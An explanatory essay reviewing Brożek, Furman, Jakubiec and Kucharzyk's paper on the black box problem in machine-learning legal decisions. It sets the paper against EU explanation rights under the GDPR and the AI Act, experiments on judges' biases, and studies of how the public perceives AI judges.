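# Brożek, Furman, Jakubiec and Kucharzyk on the black box problem in automated legal decisions

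## The paper, its four problems and what the law asks of a decision

A machine-learning system is a computer program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new ones. Lenders use such systems to score applicants, and researchers have proposed them for legal work, from small claims to advice on sentencing. The people who build such a system know what data went in and can see what decision came out, but they often cannot explain why the data led to that decision. Computer scientists and lawyers therefore call it a black box. The black box problem is the worry that people should not have to accept important decisions from a system that nobody can understand.

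Bartosz Brożek, Michał Furman, Marek Jakubiec and Bartłomiej Kucharzyk (2023) argue in *The black box problem revisited* that this worry conflates four different problems, only two of which are genuine. They work at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, in its law faculty and its Copernicus Center for Interdisciplinary Studies. Brożek had already written on law and cognitive science in *The Legal Mind* (2020) and co-edited *Law and Mind* (2021), and the paper draws on that research throughout. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published it online in April 2023 and in print in June 2024. The authors call it a short essay, which is fair, since they report no experiment, build no system, and take their evidence about how people decide from other researchers' work in psychology and neuroscience.

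### How a learning system reaches a legal decision

Their main example is an algorithm that helps judges sentence repeat offenders. It takes in the offender's personal history and the circumstances of each offence. It also draws on a database, too large for anyone to read in a lifetime, of other repeat offenders' crimes, sentences, behaviour in prison and lives after release. During training, the program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the recorded cases well. It then uses those numbers to process the new offender's details and returns a recommendation within seconds. They suggest it might find, for example, that highly intelligent repeat offenders without permanent jobs are more likely to go on breaking the law, which would be a reason to imprison them for longer.

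The designers know the general procedure because they wrote it, but they do not know which pattern determined the outcome in this offender's case, or by what steps. Reading the internal numbers hardly helps, because there may be millions of them and no single number has to match a rule that a lawyer would recognise.

One way to deal with this is to replace the black box with an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly. A parole board might add one point for each earlier conviction and two for the lack of a steady job, and refuse release above five points. Anyone could check the result by hand. The alternative is to keep the black box and attach a post-hoc explanation, an after-the-fact account of what drove the output. An engineer can produce one by changing the inputs one at a time and watching the output, or by fitting a simpler model that imitates the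 complicated one. But the imitation can be wrong. If it matches the original in nine cases out of ten, the tenth person gets an account of a procedure that the system did not follow. Even where the two models agree, they may reach the same output in different ways.

Brożek and colleagues put this distinction in a footnote, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In the main text they use "explainable" more loosely, for any system that people can understand through an external, simplified representation. They also report four principles for explainable AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One is that the explanation itself must be accurate, whether or not the output is. For example, a system could recommend a sensible sentence but give a false explanation for it.

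### Four complaints under one name

The authors then pull apart four complaints that people tend to voice in one breath.

| Problem | The worry | Verdict of Brożek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | We cannot tell exactly what an algorithm does when it reaches a decision | Not a genuine problem, though users should get a simplified description |
| Strangeness | People cannot see an algorithm as a genuine decision-maker, because it does not fit how they understand minds | Genuine and lasting |
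| Unpredictability | People dislike unexpected decisions, yet they use AI in order to find what people would not | Genuine, but with little bearing on what explanations the law should require |
| Justification | A decision reached by an untraceable process seems unable to count as justified | Not a genuine problem, provided that reasons found afterwards can justify a decision |

The abstract is blunter than the conclusion. By the end of the paper, the authors grant that only trained specialists can fully understand the more sophisticated algorithms, and that users and people with a legal or economic stake in the outcome should have access to a description they can understand. They also keep much of the demand for explainable AI but justify it differently. They argue that people need explanations because algorithms are strange to them, and that opacity has little to do with it. They resist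 holding machines to a stricter standard than judges, at least where the machine performs no worse, and they regard judges' minds as even more opaque than algorithms. How much they are conceding depends on what the law already requires of a decision, whoever makes it.

### Legal reasons and data features

Brożek and colleagues observe that the law does not define explainability. The duties that scholars connect with it differ in whether they bind private companies or public bodies, and in whether they apply only to automated decisions or to decisions of any kind. Brożek and colleagues think the most important difference may be whether a duty concerns a system as a whole or a single decision.

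The central duty of courts and administrative authorities, which is not specific to computers, is to give reasons for their decisions. They must state the facts and the legal provisions and, in a judgment, include reasoning that deals with the parties' arguments. Brożek et al. assume that the same rules would apply to automated decisions, if the law permits them at all. A system that issued judgments would then have to supply the relevant legal rules and proper arguments along with the outcome.

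Companies that automate their decisions face more specific rules, many of them from the European Union. For these, the paper relies on a 2021 article, *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning*, in which Adrien Bibal and colleagues interpret the rules in technical terms and sort them by how much a company has to reveal. On the least demanding reading, the company must reveal the main features, meaning the items of data that mattered most in the model or in a decision. Progressively stricter readings require all the features used in a decision, the combination of features, and the whole model. In the sentencing example, the offender might learn that employment and intelligence counted most, receive the full list of what counted, or find out that joblessness raised the sentence only for people of high intelligence. Under the strictest reading, she would get the model's millions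 of numbers.

None of these disclosures is a legal reason. An offender who learns that her intelligence and unemployment lengthened her sentence knows something about the model, but not whether any provision allows a court to lengthen a sentence on those grounds. Conversely, a judgment can cite the right provision and answer every defence argument without revealing what led the judge to the decision. So the paper's distinction between opacity and justification also exists in law. But lawmakers have imposed duties concerning both, and the European duties have become firmer since the paper appeared.

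### The Court of Justice on "the logic involved"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other legislation authorises. Companies that make such decisions must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Brożek and colleagues wrote, scholars still disagreed about whether those words created a right to an explanation, and the paper cites work on both sides.

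The answer came on 27 February 2025, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and pleaded trade secrecy for the rest. Oddly, the score that it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing. An expert whom the Vienna court appointed thought she should get a good deal more:

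- the personal data behind each factor and the mathematical formula;
- the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value;
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, but did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. It held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the operations does not excuse the company from explaining them. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used; the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how". It could be enough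 to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that two more years at the same address would have got her the phone contract. If the company invokes trade secrets, it has to show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. An Austrian provision that ruled out access as a general rule in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

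This does not fit well with a scale that runs from revealing little to revealing everything, since the Court of Justice of the European Union thinks a company can reveal the whole model and explain nothing. The judges are close here to Brożek and colleagues, who want the criteria for an explanation to be psychological (understanding, trust) more than technical. They differ more on why people need explanations. The Court tied the right to an explanation to contestation, because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to challenge it. That reason would still hold if everyone were used to algorithms and found nothing strange in them. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude an account that gives good grounds for a refusal but leaves out the procedure that produced it.

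The case is still an imperfect test for black boxes. The main obstacle in Vienna was secrecy, and the expert assumed there was a formula to hand over. The Court did not have to decide what a company should do when its own engineers cannot trace how the model reached its result, and the case did not involve a judge's decision. The right also applies only to solely automated decisions, although the Court had interpreted that condition broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that an automated credit score is itself a decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it in dealing with the customer.

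### The AI Act and its delayed duties for courts

The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when the paper appeared, contains a further right to an explanation, which also covers cases where a human makes the final decision. Under the current wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand from whoever used the system "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those in critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not apply where EU or national law makes a valid exception, or to the extent that EU law already provides the same right.

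Tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts, are on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples. High-risk systems include those that draft the reasoning of a judgment, draft decisions in small claims, or pick out precedents by analysing the facts of the case before the court. Transcribing a hearing and assigning cases to judges by workload do not count as high-risk uses. A tool that only sorts incoming claims by type can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it recommends whether a claim is admissible. These examples are non-binding guidance, as the Commission's *Draft Guidelines* (2026) on classifying high-risk systems leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

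The sentencing algorithm in the paper would clearly count as high-risk, as would the system sketched later in the paper, which would decide by learned pattern and then look for legal reasons. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, adds that AI may support a judge's decision-making power but should not replace it, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. A recital guides the reading of a law and is not itself a rule, but the lawmakers clearly did not have in mind a court without a human judge. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* lists the difficulty of giving reasons for decisions that come from opaque machine learning among the problems that the Act does not directly address. The duty to give reasons therefore remains a matter for the general law of procedure.

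Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including court tools, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. Systems already on the market or in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Courts probably count as public authorities for this purpose. If so, a court could start using a drafting tool in the autumn of 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

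Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

National courts began asking what Article 86 means before it applied. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025) records a question about what a consumer may learn from a service provider under the article, which arose in a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer. EU Law Radar reproduces the questions from a second reference, case C-245/25. A preliminary question is whether a court may ask about provisions that do not yet apply. Another is whether an expert can satisfy the right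 to an explanation by verifying the machine's outcome using professional skill and experience. If the answer were yes, someone could defend a result without tracing how the system had reached it, which is close to what Brożek and colleagues propose for justification.

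## Opacity: is a judge's mind the darker box?

Brożek and colleagues deal with opacity by comparing the algorithm with a human judge. In the sentencing example, we know that the algorithm looks for patterns, but not which pattern led to its recommendation. They think we would know even less about how a judge reached the same sentence, because most decisions simply appear in the mind and psychologists are still trying to find out what produces them.

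Their argument has five steps:

1. People make most, if not all, of their decisions unconsciously.
2. Science has only a tentative outline of how the mind works.
3. We know how learning algorithms work, even if we cannot explain why one of them reached a particular decision.
4. So algorithms are less opaque than judges.
5. So the law need not demand more explainability from algorithms than from people, "at least when black boxes perform no worse than humans".

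### What experiments on judges show

To support their claim about unconscious decisions, Brożek and colleagues cite, among other work, a 2001 study of American judges. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who describe the study in *Judging by Heuristic* (2002), gave a short questionnaire to 167 federal magistrate judges at an educational conference to test whether five common errors of judgment would affect them. The judges resisted two of the errors somewhat better than other people do. They did no better than anyone else on the other three: sticking too close to a number they had just seen, finding past events more predictable than they were, and overrating themselves.

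In one of the problems reported in *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007), judges set damages for a seriously injured plaintiff. Some of them first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. All but two thought the motion had no merit. Even so, the judges who had seen the $75,000 figure awarded an average of $882,000, while those who had not seen it awarded an average of $1,249,000.

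Another problem asked the judges to estimate how likely it was that negligence caused an accident in which a barrel fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 negligently. Of those, 90% break loose, compared with 1% of the safely secured barrels. Out of 100,000 barrels, 100 are badly secured and 90 of those fall, while 999 of the other 99,900 fall too. Negligence accounts for 90 of the 1,089 falls, or about 8%. Roughly 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%, and about as many chose the highest, 76–100%.

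The damages experiment is fairly good evidence of unconscious decision-making, since judges who had just rejected the motion are unlikely to have used its figure on purpose. The barrel problem is much weaker evidence. A judge who thought about it slowly, but confused the chance of a fall given negligence with the chance of negligence given a fall, would have chosen the same wrong answer as one who guessed.

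Guthrie and colleagues also draw a more moderate conclusion than Brożek and colleagues do. They think judges generally begin with an intuition and sometimes override it by deliberating. In one experiment, some judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search a car, and others decided whether to admit evidence from the same search after it had turned up drugs and a murder weapon. Knowing about the find could be expected to make the search look more reasonable, but 23.9% of judges found sufficient grounds without that knowledge and 27.7% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that the dense rules on searches may have prompted the judges to think carefully. They also warn that a difference between two groups does not mean that every judge decided intuitively. Still, sentencing often leaves judges a good deal of discretion, so it may be one of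 the areas where intuition has the most influence.

A better test is to compare the reasons judges write with what influences their decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors expected the precedent to matter more than these characteristics. It had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

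With so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. But a larger experiment had a similar result. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries an international criminal appeal and asked them to determine the prison sentence. The judges' written reasons and use of the documents differed between countries, but the researchers report no effects of precedent and no differences between common-law and civil-law systems.

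This is the strongest support for Brożek and colleagues' comparison, although it does not quite support their first premise. A judge may know that she felt sorry for a defendant and leave it out of the judgment because the law gives it no weight. The defendant cannot find the influence in the judgment, whether she concealed it or never noticed it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that judges are opaque to other people, but weaker evidence that they are opaque to themselves.

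### Knowing the procedure and knowing the reason

Whether a judge's mind is more opaque than an algorithm depends on whether we ask how the decider works in general or why it reached a particular decision. We know more about how algorithms work in general, because engineers can describe how they trained one and how it computes an output, and nobody can do as much for a brain. Brożek et al. concede that we don't know why either one reached a particular decision. They say that the mind is "much more of a black box", but they show only that we know less about its general workings.

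The offender is likely to care more about the decision. Suppose she learns that the program adjusted millions of internal numbers until its outputs fitted past cases. That is true of every sentence the program recommends, so it cannot explain why she got eight years and someone else got five. Likewise, a complete account of how neurons fire would not explain why a judge had been harsh.

Even the claim about general workings needs some qualification. John Zerilli and colleagues, who defend a similar position on opacity, point out that large teams may develop a commercial system over a long period, and people leave along the way, so perhaps nobody understands the whole system. A model can also be too large to understand even when every rule is visible. In *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI (explainable AI) in the Judiciary*, Porębski (2024) gives the example of a decision tree with 10,000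 branching points. A small decision tree is among the easiest models to follow, since each branch only requires answering a question, but hardly anyone could make sense of one this large.

Large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, widen the gap. Their builders know the training procedure but did not choose rules for how the model should treat, say, an earlier conviction. A court could ask such a model for its reasons and get a fluent answer. But that answer is also generated text, and the process that produces it does not guarantee that it matches what led to the recommendation.

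A better argument for the authors' view, which they do not use, is that algorithms are much easier to experiment on. An engineer can submit the same offender's details twice, changing only her employment, and see whether the recommended sentence changes. No one can do this with a judge, who would remember the first case. Spamann and Klöhn had to compare groups of judges, so they could not tell which individual judges the defendant's characteristics had swayed. Experiments on an algorithm can still miss things. If joblessness matters only in combination with high intelligence, changing employment alone will show no effect for an offender of average intelligence. The method also requires access to the system, which its owner may refuse. But it can answer some questions about a particular decision that we cannot answer about a human one.

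The authors concede that users need a simplified description of how the algorithm functions. That makes opacity depend on who is looking, so the same program can be clear enough to its engineers and opaque to the person it sentences. Such a description may also tell her nothing about her own case.

### From equal opacity to equal standards

If judges are at least as opaque as algorithms, does it follow that we should ask no more of algorithms than of judges? Zerilli and colleagues had already argued along these lines in more detail in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), although Brożek and colleagues do not cite them. Zerilli and colleagues object to a double standard in which critics want to inspect a machine's inner workings but are content with a person's stated reasons.

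Zerilli and colleagues base their account of what people normally want from an explanation on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, we want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a home. A list of her brain states would be useless to us. Judges also explain themselves at this level, for example by saying how much weight they gave each factor, and nobody expects them to describe the mental process that produced the weights. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give the same kind of explanation. A car insurer could tell a customer which facts counted for and against her, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They support a right to explanation, and object only to demands for a technical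 account that the recipient couldn't use.

This is a good reason not to hand an offender the source code, but a weaker reason for holding people and machines to the same standard in general. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for machines could be justified where machines can do much better than people. They saw no such justification for transparency, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that algorithms had greater potential for it than humans. But Brożek and colleagues argue something very close to that. If we do understand algorithms better than minds, it seems reasonable to ask for more information about algorithms, since we excuse judges from describing the processes in their heads largely because they cannot do it. The claim that both are equally opaque would better support equal treatment.

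The authors could answer that providing the additional information would take substantial resources or require a less accurate model. That may be true in many cases, but the argument would then rest on these drawbacks, and the opacity of judges would add little to it.

The condition that the black box must perform no worse than humans is also hard to check in sentencing. A court can compare predictions of reoffending with what happened, at least for the offenders it released, but there is no record of the correct sentence for each offender. A program might also match the judges' record because it has learned their prejudices, or those of the police who decided whom to arrest. We can't tell whether it performs as well as a fair judge without knowing what it relies on, which an explanation is partly meant to show.

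### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

In 2022 the philosopher Uwe Peters examined reasoning that Zerilli and others had used, which he named the equal opacity argument. According to this argument, people and machines are equally unable to reveal what caused their decisions, so it would be unfair to demand more of machines. Peters wrote before Brożek and colleagues published their paper, but his objection also applies to it.

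Peters begins with an experiment that seems to count against his own view. Psychologists showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the pictures and asked the participants to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The usual conclusion is that people make up their reasons afterwards, much as an explanation program can produce only a guess at what led to a black box's output.

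But when participants later chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another experiment, researchers misled people about their own answers to a political question. Many accepted the false answer and justified it, and their views were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons. So explanations that were false when people gave them still predicted what those people would do later.

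Peters explains this by what philosophers call mindshaping. When someone says "I rejected him because he lacks experience", she partly reports on her mind and partly takes on a commitment. If she hires an equally inexperienced applicant the next day, colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. That reason may therefore help cause her later decisions, even if it did not cause the first.

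A standard explanation program has no such effect on the model it explains. Peters gives the example of a system that predicts reoffending from records in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. The explanation program identifies age as the decisive factor, although the model used ethnicity. Because of the correlation, the program may still predict many of the model's outputs correctly, but it will keep producing the wrong explanation until a programmer notices. A judge who gave age as her reason would, if Peters is right, tend to pay more attention to age in future. He adds that engineers could hardly let the simple explanation program control the complicated model, since they use the model for the accuracy its complexity makes possible.

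Peters also doubts that unconscious decisions are necessarily unreasoned. A doctor or judge may learn a rule deliberately, apply it for years and then follow it without thinking. The resulting intuition is opaque, but it developed through reasoning and other people's corrections. He admits that people absorb stereotypes in the same way.

He concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than algorithmic ones. He knew of no study that had directly compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. He accepts that people sometimes fail to act on the reasons they give, though he thinks they frequently succeed. People may also place unwarranted trust in a machine that gives human-sounding reasons, because they assume that its later decisions will be consistent with those reasons.

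It is unclear whether any of this holds for judges. Peters expects the binding effect to be strong in courts, where colleagues and higher courts check what judges write. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, likewise describe an expectation that writing reasons makes judges deliberate more and keep closer to the law, though they point out that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons. The experiments with judges are not encouraging. Federal judges have spent years justifying decisions by precedent, which on Peters's account should have made precedent more important to them. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools and found the opposite. The law was strongly associated with the students' decisions, and sympathy for the defendant with the judges'.

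That covers one kind of case and a small number of judges, none of whom had to stay consistent with an earlier ruling of their own. Even where the binding effect is real, it helps future defendants more than the one the judge has already sentenced.

### Grounds for asking more of machines

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also replied to Zerilli and colleagues before Brożek and colleagues' paper appeared, and they defend the double standard directly. Their first argument starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the angle of the aircraft, and the stability system pushed the nose down. To help prevent another crash, investigators had to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it would not have helped them.

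Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that facts about the brain can matter in the same way, for instance when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But we can usually find out more about a program's design than about a brain's, and can change it more easily. They think this control makes us more responsible for what algorithms decide, and that we should therefore examine algorithms more strictly unless there is a good reason not to.

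This seems right for inspectors and courts of appeal. It is less help to the individual offender, who may have no use for the design. The aircraft example is also an easy one, because engineers could trace the fault to a particular component. With a learned model, engineers may have the whole design and still not know why it recommended a long sentence.

The second argument concerns systems whose workings do not translate into reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values. One of the quantities it relies on might be the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's, multiplied by a third and by the cube root of a fourth. No belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity. An approximate explanation might mention ears or legs, but nobody could check whether it was faithful to the model. They conclude that we have to explain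 such systems by their technical design, which is a kind of explanation we do not ask of people. A sentencing program is a less extreme case because its inputs include familiar facts such as employment and earlier offences, though it may still combine them in ways that have no name.

Cynthia Rudin, whom Brożek and colleagues cite, draws a different lesson from the same weakness and prefers interpretable models. An explanation that does not completely match the black box will be wrong about some people, and one that did match it would be the same model, so the black box would be unnecessary. With interpretable models, a court does not have to choose between an opaque machine and an opaque person. The opacity of judges is no reason to prefer a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. If the interpretable model performs worse, the court has to decide how much accuracy to give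 up for a procedure that people can check.

Porębski, who works at the same university as Brożek and colleagues, turns this into a proposal for courts. He would exclude full black boxes, those with no adequate explanation, from all judicial decisions. Civil courts could use black boxes with post-hoc explanations, since efficiency matters more there and mistakes usually cost money. Criminal courts could use only interpretable models. He grants that nobody can trace the processes in a judge's brain, but thinks the parties must at least be able to learn the declared motives for a decision, so that a higher court can assess it.

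He defends the stricter rule on the grounds that criminal law protects individuals against state power, and that an approximate explanation leaves them uncertain about their position. He adds that doubts about a tool might count as reasonable doubt and even lead to acquittals. The point about acquittals applies more to a tool that helps establish guilt than to the sentencing algorithm, which is used after conviction. The concern about state power applies to both, since the sentencing algorithm can affect how long someone spends in prison.

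Brożek and colleagues could accept part of this, because they agree that needs and risks differ between areas of law. They could not easily accept a stricter rule for the machine alone when it sentences as well as a judge does. Zerilli and colleagues would say that the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. On that view, if a prison sentence is too serious to rest on reasons that nobody can check, courts should also ask more of their judges.

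## Strangeness and unpredictability: why people resist machine decisions

If Brożek and colleagues are right that minds are more opaque than algorithms, it is odd that people accept a judge's decision without asking what went on in her head. The authors think it may be true, but somewhat shallow, to say that algorithms are just unfamiliar. Print, steam engines and electricity all seemed mysterious once, and people got used to them, so perhaps they will get used to algorithms too. A deeper explanation, in the authors' view, is that people understand one another through folk psychology, and algorithms do not fit into it.

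### How other minds come to look transparent

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behavior by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Brożek and colleagues describe it at two levels. The "phenomenological" level consists of the concepts we use openly, as when we say that a judge gave a long sentence because she believed the man would reoffend and wanted to protect the public. The "architectural" level consists of the brain mechanisms that lead us to interpret people this way, which we can't observe directly.

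The hidden level matters most to the argument because we do not notice that we are interpreting, so we seem to see directly why the judge decided as she did. Our explanation may be wrong, for example if an irrelevant number swayed her, but it feels complete, so we look no further. No explanation that we believe comes to mind for the sentencing algorithm, so we notice how little we know.

The authors ask whether this feeling of strangeness could fade. Folk psychology is partly a product of culture. Western cultures, Eastern cultures and indigenous peoples of the Amazon understand agency and decisions differently, so a future culture might accept algorithms as decision-makers. But the authors also cite 2004 work by the psychologist Paul Bloom, who holds that people have a deep-rooted tendency to distinguish physical causes, as when a stone falls, from intentional ones, as when a person reaches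 for a stone. Only intentional causes can involve a decision. People used to attribute intentions to trees and rivers, and they still treat household robots a little like persons. However, the authors doubt that anyone can see an intention behind a vital decision once they know that a "soulless" algorithm produced it. They conclude that the strangeness will last and that it, rather than opacity, creates the need for explanations.

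The inborn distinction supports this less well than it seems to. Even if everyone sorts causes into physical and intentional, that does not settle which kind algorithms are, and people have reclassified things before, as they did with rivers. So the argument depends mainly on the claim that knowing how an algorithm works stops us from seeing a mind in it. But if knowing the mechanism keeps algorithms strange, explaining it should not make them any less so, yet the authors want explanations because algorithms are strange.

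### The illusion of understanding a doctor

There is good evidence from medicine that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. They then had to explain the steps and rate their understanding again. Their average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. People had apparently been more realistic about the algorithm from the start.

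This fits the authors' account, though it does not show that folk psychology causes the illusion. The participants had to describe a medical procedure, not a doctor's beliefs and desires, and they may have felt confident only because they had seen many doctors. After the exercise, they also still rated their understanding of the doctor 0.69 points higher, down from 1.09.

The later experiments fit less well with the idea that the strangeness lasts. The researchers showed some participants a simple diagram of how the diagnosis was made, with the algorithm, for example, comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous ones. In one experiment, people who saw a diagram rated their understanding of the algorithm at 5.71, against 4.20 for those who did not, and were as willing to use the algorithm as the doctor. In another, the gap in willingness shrank from 1.08 points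 to 0.58. The researchers also placed Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. When the advertisement mentioned that the algorithm checks how similar a mole's shape, size and colour are to those of cancerous moles, 6.36% of viewings led to a click, compared with 3.29% when it said only that the algorithm checks for cancerous moles.

It would be surprising if a diagram could weaken a deep-rooted way of seeing the world so much. Brożek and colleagues could answer that a skin app only gives advice, and people may accept a machine as a tool even if they would refuse it as a judge. But Cadario and colleagues also trace people's reluctance to the feeling that algorithms are black boxes, which is how ordinary people experience the worry about opacity. Brożek and colleagues might say that this feeling is what they mean by strangeness. In that case, strangeness and opacity are hardly separate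 problems, and it means little to attribute the demand for explanations to one and not the other.

### Experiments with machine judges

When researchers ask about courts directly, people usually rate a machine judge as less fair than a human one. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found this "human-AI fairness gap" in two experiments. The gap narrowed when litigants got a hearing before the AI judge and when its decisions were easier to interpret. It also depended more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on doubts about whether a machine could understand the people before it, which is the opposite of what the strangeness thesis suggests.

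A larger study gives the thesis better support. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the last word. When a human had the last word, the fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions disappeared overall, even if the human barely examined the recommendation. Among Black liberals, it closed only partly. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where a person's nominal check makes a bad algorithm look legitimate.

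A judge who glances at a recommendation probably adds little accuracy, but she lets people attribute the decision to someone with beliefs and intentions, which is roughly what the strangeness thesis predicts they would want. But she also gives them someone to hold responsible, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two they wanted.

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, reported a result less favourable to human oversight. Their 1,800 participants generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. Black participants trusted the AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did, and thought them fairer. In a summary of an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' study, published by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE (2025)), the gap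 between human and robot courts was similarly smaller among Black participants than among White ones. These groups should not differ in an inborn way of sorting causes, but they might differ in their experience of human judges. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and police treat Black people less fairly than White people.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found that reasons specific to the case narrowed the difference in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. They showed 4,250 Germans letters from public authorities about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application, either signed by an official or described as fully automated. Without such reasons, participants rated the human decisions at least 0.47 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The difference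 fell to 0.17 when the letter named the cause of the decision, for instance that the chosen daycare centres were full, and to 0.21 when it explained what would have changed the outcome.

By their estimates, an automated decision that gave a specific cause scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision that gave no reasons. So the lack of reasons bothered people more than the lack of a human decision-maker. People were judging administrative letters about others, and someone facing prison may feel differently. Still, the result suggests that much of the demand for explanations has little to do with machines.

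Some experiments find no preference for humans. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked Japanese participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a murder trial. An experienced judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the other way round. Participants gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). In the first experiment, mitigating circumstances lowered the average from 5.20 to 3.43, but whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no detectable difference. The second experiment, with another 1,731 people, also found no preference. These results are limited evidence of equal trust, because the judge and the AI always disagreed, so participants may have given both the same weight or ignored both. More than half of the first sample also failed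 an attention check, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis.

### Seeing a mind in a machine

Brożek and colleagues' prediction that strangeness will last depends on people not attributing intentions to something they know is an algorithm. But people attribute them quite readily. In one experiment reviewed in *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), de Graaf and Malle found that people explain a robot's behaviour by mental states much as they explain a human's, and seem comfortable with the idea that robots have beliefs and knowledge.

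Judgments of blame vary more. People blamed a chatbot that tweeted hate speech less than a human who did the same, and held autonomous weapons less responsible than humans for a war crime. But they blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers for accidents, and AI systems about as much as people for reckless decisions. People were also more inclined to blame more sophisticated models.

None of this refutes Brożek and colleagues outright. Someone can say a robot "thinks" the door is locked without believing it has a mind, just as people say a thermostat "wants" the room warmer. And someone who does attribute beliefs to a machine may still refuse to let it send anybody to prison. But then the authors need another reason why people reject machines as judges, since a general inability to see machines as intentional will not explain it.

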